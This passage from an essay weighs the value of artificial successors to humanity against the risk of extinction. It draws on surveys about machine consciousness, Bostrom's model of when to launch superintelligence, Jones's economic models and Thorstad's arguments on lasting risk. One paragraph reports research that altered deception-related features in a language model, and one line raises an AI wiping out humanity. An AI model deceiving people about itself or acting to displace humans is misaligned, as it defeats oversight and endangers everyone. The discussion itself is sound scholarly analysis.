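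In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça answer that we can try to prevent extinction while preparing successors as insurance. They want successors only if prevention fails. Erler accepts that it might be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest hybrid successors that would combine computers with brain tissue grown in a laboratory. These might be more likely to feel something, but they would need nutrients on a planet where little else could live.

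### Would they be conscious?

A successor's future could lack value because the successors feel nothing, have bad lives, care about nothing worthwhile, or start well and later change. If we are 80 percent sure of avoiding each problem, and the four are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. They probably aren't independent, because designers who took care over one would tend to take care over the others. The true figure might therefore be higher.

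Whether machines could feel anything is the most disputed of these questions. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes the two main camps. Computational functionalists think consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so a computer that processed information in the right way would be conscious. Biological naturalists think consciousness is a biological phenomenon and doubt that a machine could have it. They can point out that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Functionalists can reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that consciousness may be like calculation in this respect.

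Much of the research assumes functionalism. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a 2026 overview, describes how Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took fourteen indicators of consciousness from leading scientific theories and looked for them in AI systems. They concluded in 2023 and again in 2026 that no current system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that engineers could probably use existing techniques to build a system with many of the indicators. A biological naturalist could accept both conclusions and still doubt that such a system would feel anything.

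We can't settle this by asking the machines whether they have experiences. Cameron Berg and colleagues adjusted deception-related features inside a language model. The model claimed to have experiences in 96 percent of its responses when they suppressed these features, and in 16 percent when they strengthened them. This makes it less likely that the claims are lies. But a model that learned to talk from people may be repeating their habit of describing experiences without intending to deceive.

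Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The respondents included philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% likely |
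| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% likely |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% likely |
| Will one exist by 2050? | 50% likely |
| Will one exist by 2100? | 65% likely |
| Could some brain simulations have experiences? | 88% likely |
| Could some machine-learning systems have experiences? | 70% likely |
| Could a computer have welfare without experiences? | 10% likely |

Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented in their survey. Other surveys also show more confidence about future machines than present ones. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports one by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, who recruited 247 people through consciousness conferences. Six percent said that some current AI systems are conscious, and 39 percent said that some future ones will be. The survey had no "don't know" option.

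None of these figures tells us how likely it is that a particular successor would be conscious. Someone can be 90 percent sure that a conscious computer is possible and still doubt that a particular factory is making one. In arguing for replacing humanity, Shiller assumes that we could make minds that really are conscious. If we were wrong about this, we would bring about a normative extinction while believing we had done something generous.

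### Would their lives be good, and their aims worthwhile?

Caviola and Saad also asked how well digital minds would be doing overall ten years after the first one appeared, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5, slightly positive, but a fifth of respondents expected the total to be negative. Optimists thought designers would make digital minds happy, perhaps because happy workers are more productive. Pessimists expected painful training, monotonous work and owners who didn't believe their machines could suffer.

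It matters a lot whether people create these minds deliberately, because nobody will have planned for the happiness of a mind that is an accidental by-product of building a better assistant. The median respondent expected humans to have created only 37 percent of these minds deliberately, though opinions were sharply divided.

McClelland proposes that even if we can't tell whether a machine is conscious, we can examine whether it has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were, and avoid building machines with many of the bad ones. This could make vast suffering less likely, if we can identify such states in an unfamiliar mind. But we still wouldn't know whether a machine with only the good states feels anything.

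Suppose a successor is conscious and happy, but its happiness comes from making paperclips. Someone who cares only about happiness might give it a high *r*, while someone who cares about art, friendship or knowledge might give it an *r* close to 0. Further research on consciousness would not settle their disagreement. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that most possible minds would not value diversity, and that a powerful one would probably take the resources that other civilisations need. A successor like that would also prevent anything better from replacing it.

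### Would the good traits last?

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how a population of conscious uploads could gradually turn into one that feels nothing. The uploads compete for work, and to save effort they hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their language processing, and finally the management of their personal lives. More efficient rivals drive out the uploads that insist on doing these things themselves. Eventually no complete minds are left, only specialised programs that trade with each other. Together these programs are far more capable than we are, but Bostrom calls the result an "uninhabited society" because nobody is there to enjoy its wealth.

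In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on drudgery. Evolution made us fond of jokes, dancing and games because this fondness helped our ancestors, but it might not help minds that can copy themselves. A population of uploads could double in days, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that copying could drive wages down to the cost of running a mind. Any upload that took time off to dance might then earn too little to survive.

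Play might survive as a way for uploads to show off their abilities. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can maintain one, and an upload's wit might impress customers in the same way. Bostrom doubts this, because uploads wouldn't need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, just as banks already prefer to check a customer's accounts rather than judge his wealth by his watch.

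Bostrom doesn't predict that any of this will happen. Perhaps specialised programs would work well only when fitted together into something like a human mind. If competition does favour mindless systems, his remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise complete minds. He thinks this would require a single authority at the top of the world order, since any country that tried it alone would fall behind. But he says that authority could be a world dictatorship, so the remedy could be dangerous too.

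This kind of change would lower *r* only if successors are more vulnerable to it than humans, who could also upload themselves and then lose consciousness bit by bit. Suppose that successors have a 1 percent chance per century of permanently losing consciousness, and humans a 0.1 percent chance. On average, successors would stay conscious for about 100 centuries and humans for about 1,000. If both could otherwise last for a million years and would live equally well while conscious, *r* is about 0.1. Humans may well be less vulnerable, because we reproduce slowly and can't easily replace parts of our brains with cheaper ones.

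### How doubt enters r

If we don't know *r*, we can use its expected value, or average. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the successors are conscious and live so well that their future is worth 1.5, and a 60 percent chance that they feel nothing and their future is worth 0:

expected r = 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.6

This is below the 0.71 that justified building the colony of artificial minds, even though the successors' future would be better than ours if they were conscious. Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of vast suffering, forty times as bad as the human future is good, which reduces the chance that they feel nothing to 58 percent:

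expected r = 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.58 × 0 + 0.02 × (−40) = −0.2

On these figures, an empty world would be better than one with the successors. The −40 is invented, but easily copied minds could become very numerous. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey thought that digital minds' combined capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind.

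The same fact makes vast happiness possible. A 2 percent chance of a future worth +40 would cancel out the chance of one worth −40. Anyone who thinks the average is negative therefore needs a reason to think vast suffering is more likely than vast happiness, or to give suffering more weight. One such reason is that people might neglect minds they regard as tools. But some people would try to create bliss, and hardly anyone would try to create misery on that scale.

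### Should we take the average?

Averaging at least takes every possibility into account. Someone who refuses any successor that might not be conscious would have to reject one that is 99 percent likely to be conscious and have a wonderful life.

But the probabilities are little more than guesses. If a second person thinks the chance of conscious successors is 10 percent instead of 40, and a third thinks it is 80, their expected values of *r* are 0.15 and 1.2. The second should refuse to build the colony and the third should build it, and we have no track record to show which of them judges such things better. Humanity can replace itself only once, so we can't average over many cases or correct our estimates when they prove wrong, as an insurance company can when it covers thousands of houses.

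Suppose we could choose between a human future worth 1 for certain and a successor with a 60 percent chance of being worth 2 and a 40 percent chance of being worth 0. The successor has the higher expected value, 1.2. A cautious person might still choose the human future, because with the successor there is a 40 percent chance that nobody would ever feel anything again. It seems reasonable to give up some expected value to avoid that risk, though it is hard to say how much.

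Caution doesn't always favour humans, because humans might die out anyway. In the earlier example, building the colony cut the chance that nothing continues from 10 percent to 2 percent, but created a 28 percent chance that the machines displace us. If there is a 60 percent chance that the machines feel nothing, the chance of a future with no human and no conscious successor is

2% + 0.6 × 28% ≈ 19%

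The colony nearly doubles the chance of an empty future, which it was meant to guard against. If we were 90 percent sure that the machines would be conscious, that chance would fall to about 5 percent, and a cautious person would have a reason to build the colony.

In Lavazza and Vilaça's scenario, humans are doomed whatever we do, so unconscious robots could not leave the world any emptier than having no successor would. The main danger is that the robots might suffer. Someone very worried about suffering might therefore prefer robots that almost certainly feel nothing, though these would preserve much less of what we value.

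Doubt also makes it hard to know how to treat machines that exist alongside us. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the problem in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023). We might enslave and kill millions of machines that turn out to be persons if we deny them rights, but granting full rights to machines that feel nothing might sacrifice human interests to protect machines that have no interests.

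### Which successors would we know most about?

We would have much better evidence about some successors than others.

| | Modified humans | Uploads | Newly designed minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to a human brain | Very close | Same organisation, different material | Often slight |
| Value of their reports | About the same as ours | High if functionalism is true | Low if they learned from human writing |
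| Main doubt | Whether an edit has dulled some feeling | Whether a simulation can feel | Whether they feel, and what would be good for them |
| Could live on an Earth uninhabitable for humans | Only with drastic changes | Yes, with power and repairs | Yes, with power and repairs |

Modified humans would have living brains and human parents. If an edit made people less able to enjoy music, they could compare themselves with unedited relatives and report the loss. This comparison would become harder over many generations, especially if no unedited people remained.

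For uploads, most of the doubt is about whether functionalism is true. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that simulated brains would probably still meet the tests scientists propose for consciousness, because they closely resemble the conscious brains they copy. But a perfect copy would say it was conscious even if biological naturalists were right and it felt nothing. If uploads are conscious, we would at least know a lot about what makes them happy, because they would start with human memories and desires.

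Newly designed minds are the hardest to judge. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed questioning a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, which a conscious being might find easy to grasp. Lavazza and Vilaça concede that advanced language models could easily pass such a test. Questioning a machine that had never read anything about consciousness would be more informative, but it might lack the language to answer.

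Modified humans are the successors we would understand best, but they are the least useful as insurance against extinction because they would probably die in the disasters that uploads and robots could survive.

### Keeping humans while we find out

We can still create successors later if we keep humans in existence, but letting unconscious machines replace us would probably be final. The machines might go on writing moving poems about their feelings, but no one would be left who knew from their own case what an experience is.

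We can estimate what it would be worth to find out first. With a 40 percent chance that *r* is 1.5 and a 60 percent chance that it is 0, building the colony now is worth 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.6, or about 0.87, and not building it is worth 0.90. If research could tell us the true value of *r*, we would build the colony only if *r* was 1.5, when building is worth 1.12. The expected value would then be

0.4 × 1.12 + 0.6 × 0.90 ≈ 0.99

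Knowing the answer is therefore worth about 0.09, nearly as much as removing the 10 percent risk of extinction. Even someone who would build the colony immediately has a reason to wait. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that *r* is 1.5, building now is worth about 0.95 and finding out first is worth about 1.03. Waiting is better for her unless the delay would waste more than about 60 percent of the value a good colony would add.

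Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents were sympathetic to a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. Only 8 of 65 thought it would be bad. Supporters said it would give us time to learn how to make digital minds happy, and that we could still use unconscious AI in the meantime. Critics said far more computing power might be available when the ban ended, so digital minds could arrive suddenly and in enormous numbers. They also said we would miss the chance to learn from a few early ones, and that a temporary ban could become permanent, which would be a great loss if digital minds would have had good lives.

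People often justify delaying AI by the immense value of future civilisation. *The standard case for delaying AI* also objects that an AI that wiped out humanity might build a great civilisation of its own. That is true, but we don't know whether anyone in that civilisation would feel anything, so we have reason to find out before we take the risk.

The case for waiting is weaker if research can't settle the question. If research had only a one in four chance of settling it, the benefit in the first calculation would fall from about 0.09 to 0.02. According to the overview of consciousness research, Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind expect that people may go on disagreeing about machine consciousness whatever scientists find. In that case we might never be sure enough to let machines replace us, but we could still create some to live alongside us. If they felt nothing, there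 would still be people whose lives had value.

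## How much risk of extinction is worth accepting?

Once someone has a value for *r*, whether it comes from a theory of population ethics or from averaging over their doubts about successors, they can compare technologies with a short sum. Final extinction counts for 0 and continued human life for 1, so

expected value = P(humans continue) + r × P(only successors continue)

In the colony example, this sum settled a yes-or-no choice. Usually there are also faster and slower ways to develop a technology, and the best choice depends on which of them are available.

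### Four options

Suppose a society can do nothing or follow one of three plans. Under plan A, it hands the world over to hardy artificial minds. Under plan B, it develops such minds quickly and hopes to live alongside them. Under plan C, it develops them slowly, with more safeguards, and uses them only to protect people. All the probabilities are invented.

| Option | Humans continue | Only successors continue | Nothing continues | Expected value |
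|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| A: hand over | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0.98*r* |
| B: fast | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.80 + 0.15*r* |
| C: slow | 93% | 0% | 7% | 0.93 |

C is better than doing nothing at any value of *r*, because it gives humans a better chance of survival and creates no successors. Moving from C to B lowers the chance of human survival by 13 percentage points and raises the chance of successors by 15, which is worthwhile only if *r* is above 13/15, or about 0.87. Moving from B to A lowers the first by 80 points and raises the second by 83, so *r* must be above about 0.96. C is therefore best when *r* is below about 0.87, B when it is between 0.87 and 0.96, and A when it is higher.

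C has a higher risk of final extinction than A or B, but it is still the best plan for anyone who values a successor's future at half or even four fifths of ours. Someone who wanted only to minimise that risk would choose A, which makes the end of humanity certain.

If C were not on the list, B would beat doing nothing for anyone with an *r* above 0.67. People with an *r* between 0.67 and 0.87 would therefore choose the fast plan only because the slow one was missing. Small errors in the probabilities can also change which plan is best. If B carried a 7 percent risk of extinction instead of 5, and a 13 percent chance of successors instead of 15, it would never be the best plan, and the choice would switch directly from C to A at an *r* of about 0.95.

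### The interests of people alive now

The sum gives every human future the same value, but a technology might make human lives much longer or better. People might then accept some risk of extinction even if they cared nothing for successors. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk people alive today should accept, for their own sakes, to get superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for people alive today either.

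He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch went well, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If launching now has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

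(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the right comparison is between 60 years and 40, and the break-even risk is 33 percent.

More generally, let *m₀* and *m₁* be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q₀* and *q₁* be the quality of life before and after. Launching immediately is better than never launching if

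x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life became twice as good but only 20 years longer, for example, the break-even risk would be 67 percent.

### When to launch

We don't have to choose between now and never, because safety research may reduce the risk while we wait. In the next version of Bostrom's model, waiting another year makes a launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit from it. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance, which happens when the risk has fallen to

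p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here *s* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. It is about 0.105 if each year's work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
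| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. It is short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when research is very fast, because the work is soon done.

In this model, a rule based on the interests of existing people doesn't postpone the launch forever, even though the set of existing people keeps changing. The formula for *p* doesn't depend on the date, so people who repeat the calculation later will aim for the same level of risk, and by then they will be closer to it.

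Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because most of the benefit of launching comes centuries later. If people discount each later year by 3 percent, the best delay in the 10 percent row rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years, because people who discount the future want the better life to start soon. Even if life would become infinitely good, they should still wait about three and a half years, until the risk had fallen to 34 percent, because they would miss that life if they died in the launch.

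Bostrom also considers people who dislike gambling with their lives. Few of us would accept a coin toss that would either double our remaining years or kill us immediately. Giving less weight to each additional year lengthens the delays somewhat but doesn't change the general pattern.

Other medical progress could change it much more. If ordinary research cut death rates to a tenth, people could expect to live 400 more years without superintelligence. The best delay in the 10 percent row would then be about 32 years, and the risk at launch would be less than 2 percent. The case for taking a large risk soon therefore depends on having no safer way to live much longer.

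The best launch date also depends on the person. Someone who is 85 and ill may not live another nine years, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. If we give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, who tend to have fewer years left, we should launch sooner.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

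### Objections to the bargain

The calculation uses a narrow person-affecting view and gives no weight to future generations or successors, so *r* has no effect on the answer. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In discussion of the paper, he added that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

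The model also includes only two outcomes, a quick death or a long good life. A launch could instead leave people alive under a permanent tyranny. If a launch had a 10 percent chance of leading to 1,400 years of life as bad as the long good life would be good, the break-even risk of death would fall from 97 percent to about 77 percent.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that most people don't want only to maximise their own years of healthy life, and that many also want humanity to continue. He suspects that if you asked people how large a risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent. Bostrom considers that people care about each other but argues that this makes little difference, because grandparents who want to wait for their grandchildren's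 sake are offset by grandchildren who want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. His argument can't settle the matter for people who care about grandchildren not yet born.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would be too much, but that at least a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone takes such a risk. This is a strong objection to the comparison with surgery, because a patient decides whether to have her own operation, whereas a launch would put eight billion people at risk, including those who had refused.

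His last charge is that whenever anyone objects to the reckless policy the paper seems to support, Bostrom can answer that "it was only a calculation." Bostrom does write that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, but he also offers a slogan about moving quickly, which readers are more likely to remember than the qualification.

Another critic, writing on an online forum, started from one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says that the risk in the model can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Compare two launches:

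- In the first, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years.
- In the second, 97 percent of people certainly die and the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years.

Each person's chances are the same in both launches, so the two are equivalent in the simple model. But the second launch would kill about 7.8 billion people for the benefit of 240 million, and almost everyone would call it monstrous. The critic adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the *first* launch is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive to have descendants. So if we reject the second launch, we should reject the first too.

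Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise if the risk were below that level. He said that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. He also pointed out that the second launch would have very unequal results, and that some people care about equal results as well as equal chances.

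His first point is correct, but the difficulty remains because large risks are also acceptable under the later models. In the 5 percent row of the table, it is optimal to launch when the risk is 32 percent. Waiting sixty years would reduce the risk to about 2 percent, but at the model's death rate only 22 percent of the people now alive would live to benefit. Launching at 32 percent is therefore better under the model, because the calculation leaves out everyone born in the meantime. The point about inequality is better. People may reasonably prefer to share one fate, as a family might rather face a danger together than choose who will survive. But it is hard to believe that this preference is strong enough to make a monstrous choice acceptable.

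### Adding future generations

We can put future people back into the simple model. Let *F* be the number of years of life that future people would have for each person alive now, and suppose that humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. Launching now is then better than never launching if

(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F

or, rearranged,

x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

Sagan's 500 trillion future people amount to 62,500 for each person alive now. If each of them lives for 70 years, *F* is about 4.4 million, and the break-even risk falls from 97 percent to 0.03 percent. Even if we count a future person's year at a hundredth of a living person's, the break-even risk is about 3 percent, so very little concern for future generations is enough to overturn the result.

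However, humanity might also die out without superintelligence. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 10 percent, and a successful launch would remove that risk, the break-even risk is about 10 percent. When the future is very large, the risk worth accepting from a technology is roughly the risk it would remove.

If a failed launch would kill every human but leave successors, *r* matters again. With the same 10 percent danger from other causes, the break-even risk for a very large future is about

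0.10 / (1 − r)

which is 20 percent when *r* is 0.5 and 50 percent when it is 0.8.

Bostrom himself made the best-known case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that every year's delay in settling other galaxies loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that the chance of ever settling them matters far more than the date. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. Reducing the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1 percent of the total. On the impersonal view, a delay could therefore easily be right even if it deprived every living person of a chance of a 1,400-year life.

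Waiting has a cost on this view too, because something else might destroy humanity first. We can find the best date with the same reasoning as before if we replace the yearly chance that a person dies with the yearly chance *h* that humanity does. The best risk at launch is then

p = h / (h + s)

Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of it a year. If *h* is 0.1 percent, we should wait about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1 percent. If *h* is 1 percent, we should wait about 17 years and launch at a risk of 9 percent. On the person-affecting view, we should wait 9 years and launch at a risk of 19 percent. The two views give such different dates mainly because a person is much more likely to die in a given year than a species is to go extinct.

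### Wealth or longer lives?

Superintelligence might make people rich without making them live longer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) examines how much extinction risk extra wealth could justify.

In Jones's first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. Jones made up both figures. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The first year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6 percent, which is 1 percent of six years' consumption. Using AI is worthwhile at first, but becomes less so as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. In the model, they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

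How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich they are. Jones finds that people should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer at a 4 percent risk. When γ is 3, they should accept a total risk of only 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all, because the first year would cost the equivalent of 12 percent of consumption.

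His second model has a single all-or-nothing risk at the start. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

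When γ is 2, infinite wealth could justify a risk of only 7 percent because the welfare that consumption can bring is limited. An average American today already has six sevenths of the maximum, and ordinary growth will provide about half of the rest anyway, so infinite wealth would add only about a fourteenth. Longer life isn't subject to this limit. It is also, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk, since people are exchanging one chance of dying for another.

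Giving more weight to the distant future pushes the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent. In one of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born every year, so doubling their lifespan permanently doubles the population. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for that.

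Jones compares using the AI now with never using it, so his result doesn't refute the case for patience. If people could get the same long lives fifty years later at a much lower risk, the population would double anyway, and using the AI early would gain only fifty years. He says it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. He also admits that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and that many would disagree.

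Even if a risk is worth taking, it can be worth paying a lot to reduce it first. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a 2025 follow-up, Jones points out that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income per person in the United States. He ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how far money could reduce it. On average, the best amount to spend was 8 percent of a year's national income, even though he placed no value on future generations. In a third of the simulations, spending nothing was best because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it.

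### Tiny chances of enormous futures

Once future generations count fully, they can outweigh almost everything else. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Häggström recalls a claim Bostrom made in 2013, that cutting existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The calculation is

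10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

or a hundred million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such sums literally.

This reasoning doesn't always favour safety. Suppose humanity could either be certain of those 10¹⁶ good lives on Earth or take a gamble with a one in a trillion chance of filling the Milky Way with 10³⁶ people. If the gamble fails, everyone dies. The gamble's expected value is 10²⁴ lives, a hundred million times more than the safe option, so anyone who maximises the expected number of good lives must accept almost certain extinction. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*, the view that any chance, however small, can outweigh any certain good if the possible gain is big enough.

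Most people find it absurd to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous prize to a certain good, but this conclusion is hard to avoid. The argument uses a series of gambles that starts with a certain good. At each step, the chance of winning falls by 1% of its previous value and the prize becomes ten times larger. Each step looks like an improvement, since refusing ten times the prize to avoid such a small loss of probability seems timid. But after about 2,750 steps, the chance of winning is one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the last gamble is better than the certain good.

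Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory must accept one of three unattractive results. It can be reckless and have us give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something enormous. It can be timid and sometimes have us pass up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that we should accept fanaticism, which is roughly the first result, because the alternatives are worse. For example, he thinks people who reject it must sometimes let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

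A rule of ignoring very small probabilities gives different answers depending on how we divide up the danger. If we assess each year separately and ignore anything less likely than one in a million, we would never count a danger with a one in ten million chance of killing everyone each year, even though over a thousand years the chance adds up to about one in ten thousand. A more moderate view is that reason allows a range of attitudes to long odds, so one person could take such a gamble and another refuse it without either making a mistake.

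The four plans at the start of this discussion don't depend on fanaticism. Plan C lowers the risk of extinction by three percentage points compared with doing nothing, and people routinely install smoke alarms to guard against much smaller risks. The objection applies to arguments in which the probability is tiny and an option looks good only because the possible gain is so large.

### If the danger never ends

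These calculations assume that if humanity survives the present danger, it will probably last a very long time. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely this century should doubt that assumption, because the next century may be just as dangerous.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *d*. The expected value of the future is then

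v × (1 − d) / d

If *d* is 20 percent, this is only four centuries' worth of value. If it is 0.1 percent, it is nearly a thousand.

Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't affect later centuries. Reaching the end of this century is worth *v*/*d*, counting the century itself and everything we can expect afterwards. We raise our chance of reaching it by *fd*, so the gain is

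fd × v/d = fv

Removing *all* of this century's risk is therefore worth exactly one century of human life, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect after this century, and the two effects cancel out. A project that cut this century's risk by a trillionth of its size would gain a trillionth of a century's value, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

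He then considers assumptions more favorable to reducing risk. If the value of successive centuries grows in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth half the value of the present century when *d* is 20 percent, and fifty times its value when *d* is 0.2 percent. If we could cut the risk by 10 percent in *every* century, with no growth and a *d* of 20 percent, the gain would still be only five ninths of a century's value. In these cases, the higher we think the risk is, the less a 10 percent cut is worth.

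Thorstad thinks the best way to avoid this conclusion is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which says that the danger is high now but will soon become very low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in this century and the next, and 0.001 percent per century after that. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is then worth about 1,600 centuries, instead of a tenth of a century. But the dangerous period has to be short. If it lasted twenty centuries, the same cut would be worth only about 29 centuries, because we would probably die out before reaching safety. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports the hypothesis.

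His critics answer that we needn't be confident of reaching safety. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that his result holds only if there is almost no chance that the risk will ever fall to nearly zero. Even if the two-century time of perils has only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth about 16 centuries. A 1 percent chance is also too large to raise the worry about fanaticism, which concerns minute probabilities.

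*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than people assume. Suppose one expert puts it at 0.1 percent a year and another at 0.01 percent, and we trust them equally. Humanity can expect to last 1,000 years if the first is right and 10,000 if the second is, for an average of 5,500. The lower risk estimate has far more influence on this average because it contributes most of the expected years. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against someone who is certain that the danger will last than against someone who thinks it likely.

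Lasting danger would also change the comparison with successors. If humans face a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, they can expect four more centuries. Successors who lived just as well but faced only a 2 percent risk could expect 49, which would make *r* about 12 on the total view. A persistently high risk to humans therefore makes it less valuable to protect them for one more century, and much more valuable to create successors, provided the successors would be safer. If the danger comes from powerful technology in the hands of rivals who don't trust each other, artificial minds that compete with each other might face it too.

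## How far can these comparisons guide public policy?

Anyone who has chosen a value of *r* can use it to choose between technologies. A government has a harder job, because it acts for millions of people who would choose different values of *r*, most of whom have never considered the question. It also needs the authority to make such a choice, some idea of the long-run results, and a way to reverse the choice if it was a mistake.

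### What people think about extinction

The Oxford researchers Schubert, Caviola and Faber ran the experiments on Parfit's comparison that the Future of Life Institute summarised. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the step from 0 to 80 percent or the step from 80 to 100 percent made the bigger difference. Someone who picks the second step agrees with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad.

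The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to one of five versions of the question. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
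| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The sterility version comes closest to a peaceful replacement, since nobody dies early. It doubled the British share, but the American increase was small enough to be due to chance. In the utopia version, participants were told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. A successor might preserve both, so we can't infer from the high figures in the last row how people would judge an extinction that left a successor.

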